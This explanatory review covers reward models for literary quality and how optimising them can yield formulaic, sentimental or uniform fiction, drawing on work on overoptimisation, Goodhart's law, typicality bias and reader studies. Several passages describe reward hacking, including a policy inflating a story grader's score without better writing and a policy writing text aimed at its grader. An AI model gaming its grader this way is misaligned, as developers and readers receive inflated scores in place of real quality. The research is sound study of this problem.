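# Reward models for literary quality and the risk of formulaic emotional writing

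## How stories are scored and how models are trained on the scores

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. In the second, called post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers suit the people who use it. They first train it to imitate good answers. Then they score many answers that the model writes itself and train it to write more like the ones that scored well. Post-training includes fiction, so features that raise a story's score become more common in the stories the model writes.

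Scores for fiction often come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which of two texts a judge would prefer. Its score is a measurable proxy for literary quality. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool developed with writers, summarises the usual complaints of writers who have worked with language models: repetition, clichés, little subtext, and predictable, moralistic endings. Whether the scoring helps to cause these problems depends on how the scores are produced.

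### Why a story has no answer key

Mathematics and code are easy to score. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, or it runs the code against tests. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum that starts with such tasks, passes through questions with loosely structured answers, and ends with creative writing and open conversation, which have no reference answer. A program can't score a story by matching it to a reference because two authors can take the same prompt in different directions and both write a good story.

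Asking people does not fully solve the problem, because careful readers disagree. In *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), two paid annotators, kept from a pool of four after a screening round, rated the same pieces on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed by 1.13 points on average, and their weighted kappa was 0.36, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One annotator gave a ghost story a 4 and found it "deeply creative", while the other gave it a 1 and found it neither scary nor a ghost story. They agreed most on whether a piece fulfilled its prompt, which is the part of the task that comes closest to being checkable, and less on matters such as atmosphere and showing versus telling.

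### Where the preferences come from

Suppose the prompt is "A piano tuner visits a house where nobody has played for eleven years." A model writes two stories, a judge reads both, and the developer records which one won. The two stories and the recorded choice form a preference pair, and training a reward model takes thousands of these pairs. Developers can use several quite different kinds of judges.

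Large companies usually use paid annotators. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a writing reward model at Tencent on 200,000 samples, each containing a prompt, two responses and a person's choice of the better one. Experts cost more, so the datasets they label are smaller. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, had professional screenwriters label a little over 4,000 story pairs, recording their choices but not their reasons. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used readers who had trained for a Master of Fine Arts, the standard American degree in creative writing, and who explained their choices.

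Upvotes are a free way to score stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) made 43,827 training pairs from stories posted to a Reddit writing forum. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counted as the winner. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser, because older stories have had longer to collect votes.

The judge can also be another model, or no judge at all. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, assembled about 100,000 pairs by mixing methods:

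- In about 6,000 pairs, both stories are by people and the one with the higher readership wins.
- In about 30,000, a human story beats a version of itself that a language model has deliberately damaged, for example by rewriting the ending.
- In about 10,000, a model's continuation written with sight of the human author's original beats one written without it.
- For the rest, which by subtraction is roughly half, one language model wrote two stories and another chose between them.

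The dataset records a Reddit vote, a screenwriter's opinion and the fact that a human wrote the story in the same way, as "chosen" and "rejected", although they are quite different kinds of evidence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If forum readers reward a clever twist but never notice a flat last line, a model trained on their votes is unlikely to learn to detect one.

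### From preferences to a score

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form that reward models use:

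P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the first piano-tuner story scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives about a 69% chance that the first is preferred. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because the formula uses only the difference. A reward of 1.2 therefore means that the judges behind the training data would probably have picked the story over one that scored lower, not that it is good in any absolute sense.

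The reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the judge chose the first story and 1.17 if the judge chose the second, so an unexpected verdict changes the model more than an expected one.

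Giving each story a single score loses a lot of information. If half the judges love a story for its open grief and half dislike it for the same reason, the best-fitting scores for that story and a middling rival are equal, just as they would be for two stories that no judge could tell apart.

### Other kinds of grader

Some developers want reasons as well as a score, so they use generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Jia and colleagues trained one that takes two responses, draws up principles suited to the writing task, writes a critique, and then gives each response a score between 0 and 10. Its training still depends on preference pairs, because it is rewarded for scoring the chosen response higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which provides human-labelled pairs for many tasks, treats generative reward models as an alternative to plain Bradley–Terry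 reward models and trains both.

An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts, without that training, to rate a story or compare two, so its ratings reflect whatever preferences it already has. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric of Rajendhran and colleagues is unusually detailed. It awards up to 100 points for six broad achievements, including character depth and "thematic and emotional richness", and deducts up to 151 for ten kinds of fault, with a short quotation from the story to support each deduction. It deducts at most 8 points for predictability and cliché, but up to 20 for overwrought language. A developer can also derive a rubric from existing verdicts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a model study an expert grader's scores and critiques of short stories and write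 criteria that a cheaper, weaker grader can follow.

Any of these graders can score stories one at a time or compare them with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge compare every pair of stories written for a prompt, one criterion at a time, and use each story's share of wins as its reward. They argue that picking the better of two stories is easier than giving one story a score.

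### Updating the writer

The model being trained is called the policy. The common training procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several stories for the same prompt, and the grader scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each story's score to get that story's "advantage".

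If the policy writes four piano-tuner stories that earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update makes the first story more probable and the last less probable, while the middle two have no direct effect. Many versions, including those of Liao and colleagues and of Rajendhran and colleagues, also divide by the group's standard deviation. Here that is about 0.71, so the outer advantages become +1.41 and −1.41. Motwani and colleagues leave out the division, and so does *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). A training run in that paper generates 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or a little over 100,000 stories.

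Two features of this procedure can affect style. First, a story's advantage applies to every token in it. If the highest-scoring story got its reward for a sharp opening scene but ended on a platitude, training reinforces the platitude as much as the scene. Second, the procedure compares a story only with the policy's own attempts. If all four stories are sentimental, training still makes the highest-scoring one more likely, and it can't reinforce a plainer story that the policy never wrote.

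Without limits, the policy could change a great deal to raise its score. The algorithm limits each step by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start. *Creative Priming* (2026) shows the standard form in its pseudocode, β · KL(policy ‖ reference). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own output of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. A story that the policy is twice as likely to write as the reference model has a log ratio of about 0.69. A high β keeps the writing close to the reference model's, including any bad habits, while a low β lets the grader's scores shape it more. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the writing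 stays the same or gets worse, and Baldo and colleagues report this for a story reward model.

### What formulaic emotional writing looks like

Here is an invented answer to the piano-tuner prompt, or at least the end of one:

> The old man pressed a single key, and tears filled his eyes. "She used to play for me," he whispered. Something in the tuner's chest, closed for so many years, began to open. Three months later, the house was full of music again. And the tuner finally understood that some strings are never broken. They are only waiting for someone to listen.

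The feeling in the first three sentences is a stock emotion, which most readers share and familiar cues can trigger without much help from the rest of the story. The dead wife has no name and no favourite piece. A neglected garden could replace the piano with hardly a word changed. If the old man had complained that the A was now in tune, because she had always played it flat, the grief would have been particular to him. Philosophers of art have long discussed work that relies on such ready-made feeling under the name of kitsch.

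"Three months later" is a formulaic transition, a move between scenes or plot points that recurs whatever the story is about. It skips from the first note to the happy house, leaving out what the old man had to do to get there. The tuner's sudden change of heart is another. Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for habits that their story reward model seemed to encourage. The language model's list included similar transitions, such as sceptics who convert within a single scene after a short speech, and time-skips and sentimental epilogues that continue past the natural ending.

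The last two sentences then state the story's meaning. Under Rajendhran and colleagues' rubric, this is a formulaic ending, a category that includes "tidy resolutions, unearned epiphanies" and a moral as the final line.

Formulaic emotional writing here means prose that relies on these devices in place of the particulars of its story. None of them is a fault in itself. Under the same rubric, the judge should not penalise a familiar trope that a story uses well. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which compares human and model passages, includes a human passage that jumps without warning from a night in the pub to election day, while the matching model passage stays in the pub. A time-skip is formulaic when it appears regardless of what the story needs.

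### Worse, sentimental, or the same every time

Critics of machine fiction tend to run three complaints together, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A reader can test the claim that model writing is worse by comparing one story with another. Xia and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which model stories were three to ten times less likely than professional ones to pass an expert evaluation, though *Fabula* notes that newer models have been improving. Calling the writing sentimental is a claim about how a story gets its effect. Many readers like sentimental stories, so a sentimental story can win its comparison, and a grader that learned from those readers would reflect their taste accurately.

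No single story can show whether the writing is always the same, because that is a claim about a collection. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studies how models reuse character names, which doesn't harm any one story and is unrelated to sentiment. In the human study by Rajendhran and colleagues, one annotator gave a wedding speech 5 out of 5 and remarked in the same comment that the outputs were "generic when viewed side by side".

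Individual stories can be predictable and still score highly. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by generating 100 possible endings at every sentence of a story and checking how much they vary. Stories by leading models had the lowest tension of any collection tested, even where judges using rubrics rated them above professional fiction.

The usual reward does not measure how similar a model's stories are to each other, because a reward model scores one story for one prompt at a time, and GRPO compares stories only with others written for the same prompt. If the policy ends its next story, about a beekeeper, with the same thought about things that are never really broken, neither calculation accounts for the repetition.

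## Theory: why optimising an imperfect judge of writing can produce formula

A developer who trains a model to write better stories by optimising a score that tracks quality fairly well can still get formula, even though nothing in the training procedure specifies tears or a tidy last line. The general reason is Goodhart's law, which now usually means that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when people optimise the measure. The law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

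Goodhart's law does not specify how a measure diverges from the goal when it is optimised. This matters for stories because, depending on how the two diverge, the result can be bad writing or good writing that is all alike.

### Choosing the best of sixteen stories

The simplest case involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n stories for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

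score = quality + cue

where the cue is a feature that raises the score but has nothing to do with quality, such as the amount of weeping. Suppose also that quality and cue vary independently, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both have the same spread.

Measured in standard deviations of quality, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning story scores about 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.5 units above average. Quality and the weeping cue contribute equally to the spread of the score, so each accounts for half of this gain, or about 1.25 units.

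Selection benefits someone who reads a single story, because a story 1.25 units above the mean is better than about 89% of what the model ordinarily writes. But someone who reads the winners for a hundred different prompts will notice more weeping. About 62 of those stories have a level of weeping more than one unit above average, compared with about 16 in 100 before selection. The stories have improved but have also become more alike, so sameness can grow well before quality falls.

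Optimising an imperfect judge produces formula only if the judge's errors consistently favour the same recognisable feature of the text. If the errors were random, such as a tired annotator's slips, the top-scoring texts would be a little overrated but would have nothing in common.

The even split comes from the equal spreads. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables, which is that the share of the gain that goes to quality is

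Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(cue))

If the cue's spread is half that of quality, four-fifths of the gain in score comes from quality. If its spread is twice that of quality, the best of 16 scores nearly 4 units above average, but only about 0.8 of a unit comes from quality. Quality still rises in both cases. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were a grader's only flaw, true quality would always rise with the score, however hard anyone optimised. Quality can fall only if one of the assumptions fails.

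An obvious assumption to question is that the cue is independent of quality. Weeping takes up room that a story could use for something else, so more of it may mean lower quality. Suppose the cue varies twice as much as quality and has a correlation of −0.6 with it. Picking the best of 16 then lowers quality by about 0.2 units, and even picking the better of two lowers it somewhat.

An error in a proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so selecting on it can't cause a systematic decline. The same paper describes earlier work that found several possible outcomes of optimising an imperfect proxy, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The size of the error matters less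 than how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### When a few scores are freakishly high

The example also assumed normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether optimisation works can depend on this difference.

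One analysis treats the score as true quality plus an independent error and examines the average quality of texts that score above some threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the model's ordinary output. This is because an extremely high score is then most likely the result of one very large error. Such a score for a piano-tuner story would be evidence of a grading error and almost no evidence about the story. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result. It finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail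 than the goal's, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers.

A penalty for drifting from the reference model does not necessarily help. Suppose the reference model produces some odd text once in a million stories, and the grader scores it 10,000 points above everything else. A policy that produces it once in a thousand stories raises its average score by about 10, while the KL divergence is only roughly 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000001), or 0.007. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target average reward within any limit on divergence, however small.

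This is probably not how formulaic fiction comes about. The policy in the example writes nearly all its stories as before and very occasionally produces something bizarre, whereas a formula recurs across stories. There is also evidence against heavy tails in real reward models. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts from a chat model with an open reward model, the scores looked roughly normal. They then ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and reward by about 0.03. They add that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Several graders that developers use for stories are bounded, including marks out of 10 and shares of pairwise wins.

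Light-tailed graders may still be unsafe. The theorems supporting their safety assume that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption.

### Past the peak

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a model optimises an imperfect grader. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimisation.

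They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL(policy ‖ starting model)

and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R, with R = 0 at the start:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a governs the early gains and b how quickly they wear off. For best-of-n, the distance d depends only on n, because KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 16 samples gives d ≈ 1.35, and picking the best of 1,000 gives d ≈ 2.43.

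The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25, at a distance that corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 stories, but choosing from 16 already gives a gain of 0.99. Most of the benefit comes early, and further optimisation adds little before the gain starts to fall. Some evidence suggests that the best-of-n curve is more than a convenient fit, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

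They also found that larger reward models had smaller values of b, so optimising against them did less damage. More training comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. The Alibaba screenwriters' dataset is only about twice that size, though a threshold from GPT-3-era models may not apply to newer ones. A more capable policy did not delay the decline, since one with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

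In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement along the curve but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance d, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. The same d also doesn't mean the same thing for both methods, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-n for a similar effect.

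The main limitation is that the gold reward was itself another model's score, so the falling curve shows a small grader increasingly disagreeing with a large one. If both had given extra credit for a tearful reconciliation, adding one would have counted as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their design leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. For literary quality, that gap may be larger than the one between the two graders. Researchers have measured the same divergence in fiction by training a model against a story grader.

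### How a literary cue comes loose from quality

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Gao and colleagues apply the same categories to reward models, and each has a plausible counterpart in fiction.

The best-of-16 example illustrates regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score selects for both quality and errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because no measure is exact.

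Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the writing outside the range in which anyone observed the link between a feature and quality. Suppose that in the training pairs, stories with two or three concrete sensory details beat stories with none, and hardly any story has more than five. A reward model can fit those verdicts by adding points for every detail, and the policy then learns to give each object its own smell. In this case the reward model has oversimplified the relationship, but the relationship itself can also change beyond some point. One unexplained silence between two characters can create tension, but a story made up of such silences may have none. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects were mainly responsible for the fall in their gold scores, and they give answer length as an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that in this kind of failure behaviour changes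 sharply as optimisation increases, which makes it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

In causal Goodhart, the cue correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it. For example, practised writers may handle grief well and also tend to end quietly. A reward model trained on their successes could learn to reward quiet endings, and the policy would then add them to stories in which nothing has happened that calls for restraint. Restraint can therefore become a formula, just as sentimentality can. The construction of preference pairs can create the same problem. Xia and colleagues made pairs by damaging human stories, so any surface trace of the damage predicts which version is rejected, but avoiding that trace doesn't make a story better.

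Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with goals of their own. The clearest literary case may be a regular on a story forum who knows which endings collect upvotes and writes for the upvotes. A reward model trained on the forum then learns to favour those endings. A policy could in principle do something similar by writing text aimed at its grader. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones. Their models were from the GPT-3 series, so their judgement offers little reassurance about current models.

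These variants can occur together. Tears might begin as an extra that is independent of quality (regressional), then are added to stories that don't need them (causal), and finally become so frequent that readers laugh (extremal).

### A taste for the familiar

The problems described so far come from a grader that is wrong about quality. A different argument starts from the judges and concerns mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few themes, plots or phrasings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ordinary requests to a model. Three stories that had to open with "He was still in the building" were all about a detective hunting a suspect, and two of the detectives were called Miller. Five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke.

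Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to typicality bias, a tendency of judges to prefer familiar, probable text over equally good unusual text. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to rate text more highly when it is easy to process. To put the bias into the mathematics, they measure a text's familiarity by its log-probability under the model before preference training, and write the reward as

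r(text) = r_true(text) + α · log π₀(text)

Here π₀(text) is the probability that the starting model writes the text, r_true is its real merit, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

For any reward, this objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), where

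π*(text) ∝ π₀(text) · exp(r(text) / β)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is π* itself. Putting the biased reward into this expression turns the familiarity term into an extra power of π₀:

π*(text) ∝ π₀(text)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(text) / β)

If two texts have equal merit, the last factor is the same for both, so training simply raises the ratio of their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one text as the other, the trained model is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to write it. A starting ratio of 10 to 1 becomes a million to one. Where many answers are about equally good, as in fiction, a slight preference for the familiar therefore largely determines which ones the model writes, even if quality doesn't fall.

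To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from an AI assistant. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one large base model measured probability and 0.65 when another did, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of those datasets and another used labels from mixed sources.

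This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but it does not support a figure like 64 to 1 for stories. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so α must be divided by the text's length. For a 500-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.001 on the total, and with β = 0.1 the power is about 1.01 instead of 6.7. The effect can still be strong, because whole stories differ in total probability by much more than a factor of two. If one story is more predictable than another by 0.4 natural-log units per token, training would multiply its relative odds by about 10. This is in the direction the theory predicts, but far short of the collapse in the worked example.

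Some of the apparent bias that α measures could be a reasonable preference for better prose. When two answers are equally correct, one can still be clearer, and the clearer one may well be more probable. HelpSteer covers assistant answers, so the size of α for fiction depends on what readers of stories prefer.

Post-training does not necessarily give AI judges the same bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the stages of their training, testing them both as writers of very short stories and as judges of which of two stories was better. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their judgements barely moved towards the more predictable story. On an average pair, the data rule out a shift of more than about 2.7 percentage points in the probability of choosing it. The test was limited to ten prompts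 and two families of small models, and the paper cites earlier studies in which AI judges did favour predictable or typically machine-written text. The results for writers also cast doubt on typicality bias as a full explanation, because nearly all of the gain in predictability, as measured by a model from the other family, appeared at the imitation stage, before any training on preferences.

### One score for readers who disagree

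Even if no judge prefers familiar writing, a grader can also produce sameness simply because readers differ and each story gets a single score.

Imagine three unusual versions of the piano-tuner story: a comic one, a bleak one and one told entirely through repair invoices. A different third of readers loves each version and dislikes the other two. A fourth version is mild and pleasant, and nobody dislikes it. Compared with any one of the unusual versions, the mild one wins two votes out of three. When readers compare two unusual versions, each gets its own admirers' votes and the remaining readers split evenly, so the two tie. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these votes exactly are 0 for each unusual version and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the mild one.

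The votes record which story each reader chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Each reader loved one of the four stories, yet the one nobody loved gets the highest score. A single score fitted to readers who disagree can therefore favour stories that few readers dislike, though a divisive story that 60% of readers love will still beat a mild one. The effect is strongest when stories can be interesting in many ways and each way appeals to a minority of readers, which seems true of literature.

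Optimisation then exaggerates the lead. By the formula for π*, a difference of ln 2 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version over another by 2^(1/β), which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when β = 0.1. If the starting model wrote the four versions equally often, the fully trained one would write the mild version 99.7% of the time. With β = 1 the figure would be 40%. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so these figures describe the limit it moves towards. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that blamed mode collapse on the same causes, a single reward model for diverse preferences and a form of optimisation that amplifies majority tastes.

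The reward model in this example predicts the votes perfectly, unlike the grader that rewards weeping although readers are indifferent to it. A grader that has failed to learn readers' taste should improve with more comparisons, better labels or a larger model, as Gao and colleagues found for theirs. If the grader has learned that taste correctly and the policy still produces formulaic writing, those measures won't help, and a more accurate grader could even make the policy converge faster. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about typicality bias, which they expect to cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model. As a remedy, they propose changing how people prompt the finished model.

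Whether the second case counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. A reader who picks the familiar story from a pair hasn't made an error and may enjoy it more. But the reader judged only one pair, so the choice is poor evidence that they would want a hundred stories with the same ending.

### Which cues, and how soon

This mathematics does not identify the cue. The equations would be the same if weeping were replaced by restraint, smells or detectives called Miller. The training data may not determine the cue either. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising a language model against one reward model could fail to raise its score from another reward model trained on the same data. Reward models that fit the same verdicts can therefore reward different features, and the difference becomes visible only under optimisation. Combining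 several reward models reduced the problem, but some exploits survived because all the models made similar errors. Two developers using the same story pairs might therefore end up with formulas that partly overlap.

It is also unclear when overoptimisation would begin. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling overoptimises when n is large and the reward model has a fixed error. How large n must be depends on that error, which the theory takes as given. In the best-of-16 example, outputs start to become more alike with the first selection, but quality may decline only much later, if at all. Finding where quality peaks for fiction would require estimating the constants a and b from experiments on fiction. Those experiments need a measure of quality other than the grader, and the most direct one available is readers' choices.

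## What human readers reward when they compare stories

Readers' choices between stories are used both to check graders and to train reward models. If readers already favour stock emotion, the problem starts in the training data. Blind comparisons, in which readers aren't told who wrote each story, give some idea of whether readers have this preference.

### Readers can recognise kitsch and enjoy it

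*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to what readers reward when they compare stories. Its concept of kitsch comes from the philosopher Tomas Kulka, who proposed three criteria in 1996.

First, kitsch appeals to stock emotions. Its force comes from subjects such as love, family or nostalgia. Second, the audience recognises the subject instantly and effortlessly, so the work has to be competent and conventional. A toddler's copy of the Mona Lisa fails as kitsch because nobody can tell what it shows, and a painter who wanted to sell kitsch in 1900 would not have invented a new style such as cubism. Third, kitsch adds little to what its audience already associates with the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris but offers no new way of seeing the tower.

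Klinge and colleagues argue that training pushes language models towards all three criteria for kitsch. Predicting the next token favours common phrasings, and probably common emotions too, since broad feelings appear in the training data more often than any particular complicated one. Training on human preferences then promotes whatever has mass appeal. They also argue that a model's art is false because the model has no artistic intention. This argument is weaker than the others. Readers can look for the first two criteria in a text, but if a missing intention is enough to make a text kitsch, then everything a model writes is kitsch, however good it is, and no reader could find evidence against the claim.

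To compare how kitschy readers find human and AI stories, Klinge and colleagues took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash-fiction competition. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o summarised each story's premise in under 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary without seeing the original. In a pilot, 60 paid participants compared the stories in pairs, without knowing where they came from, and picked the kitschier one. They chose the AI story in 50.7% of the 485 votes.

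The apparent lack of difference is misleading because the participants meant different things by "kitsch". Their definitions fell into four groups, and the groups voted differently. In the main study, each of the 101 participants therefore first chose one of the four definitions, then applied it to five pairs of stories and said which story in each pair they had enjoyed more.

| Definition of kitsch | Participants | Votes calling the AI story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more, if they called it kitschier | The same chance, if they called the human story kitschier |
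|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Overall, readers judged the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of the 505 votes. The definition of kitsch made a large difference (Cramér's V = 0.45, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association). Only the first two definitions match Kulka's criteria. The "bad art" definition describes clumsy or boring writing, nearly the opposite of the competence Kulka requires of kitsch.

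Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of votes (95% confidence interval 62.6% to 71.0%). This share hardly depended on the definition and was between about 60% and 72% in every group.

Combined with the vote shares, the regression estimates in the last two columns of the table imply that readers who defined kitsch by its emotions enjoyed the kitschier story more about 62% of the time, and readers who defined it by its accessibility did so about 71% of the time. A reward model trained on these readers' choices as preference pairs would learn to score kitschier stories higher. Kitsch is unlikely to be the only attraction of the AI stories, though. When readers in the first group thought the human story was kitschier, they split evenly over which story they enjoyed more, so something else about the AI stories must have offset the appeal of the human story's kitsch.

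The design may also have made the AI stories more sentimental. One of the human stories begins with a man on a park bench who has a bottle tucked into the torn pocket of his denim jacket. GPT-4o summarized this as "a parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". The prompt for the AI story therefore named emotions but left out the bench and the pocket. The resulting story ends, "But maybe, just maybe, he could honor her memory by trying to change himself." A prompt with the original's concrete details might have produced a less clichéd and sentimental story.

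The study is also limited to ten pairs and one model, which is now more than two years old. It compares AI stories with human ones, whereas developers who collect preference pairs often ask people to choose between two answers from a model. Readers who prefer a sentimental AI story to an unsentimental human one may not prefer the more sentimental of two AI stories, although the table makes it plausible that they would.

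### Lay readers and experts reward different stories

Klinge and colleagues' participants were ordinary paid volunteers. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares how different kinds of judge rated the same stories. Sixty people and 60 language models were asked to write stories of up to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and to avoid the obvious plot. Three groups of judges then rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them.

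| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts and the non-experts disagree about which group of writers is better, and each rates its preferred group more than a point higher. The AI judges prefer the same group as the non-experts, by a wider margin. The experts were two graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing, so a panel of editors or novelists might have judged differently. Each non-expert rating is the median of five people's scores, and only 273 of the 431 stories have one.

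Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features that predicted each group's ratings. They measured a story's semantic diversity by its average distance in meaning from the other stories written with the same three words. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the rest (a coefficient of 0.56), while non-experts (−0.32) and AI judges (−0.58) gave them lower ratings. Non-experts and AI judges gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words, which made almost no difference to the experts' ratings.

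This could mean that lay readers penalise originality, which would fit the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, but the regression doesn't control for who wrote each story. The AI stories were longer, used more distinct words and resembled each other more, so the regression can't separate a taste for rich vocabulary from a taste for some other feature that the AI stories share.

The experts correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, so they could have marked stories down for sounding like a machine. But recognition alone doesn't explain the split between experts and non-experts, because non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still gave the AI stories higher marks.

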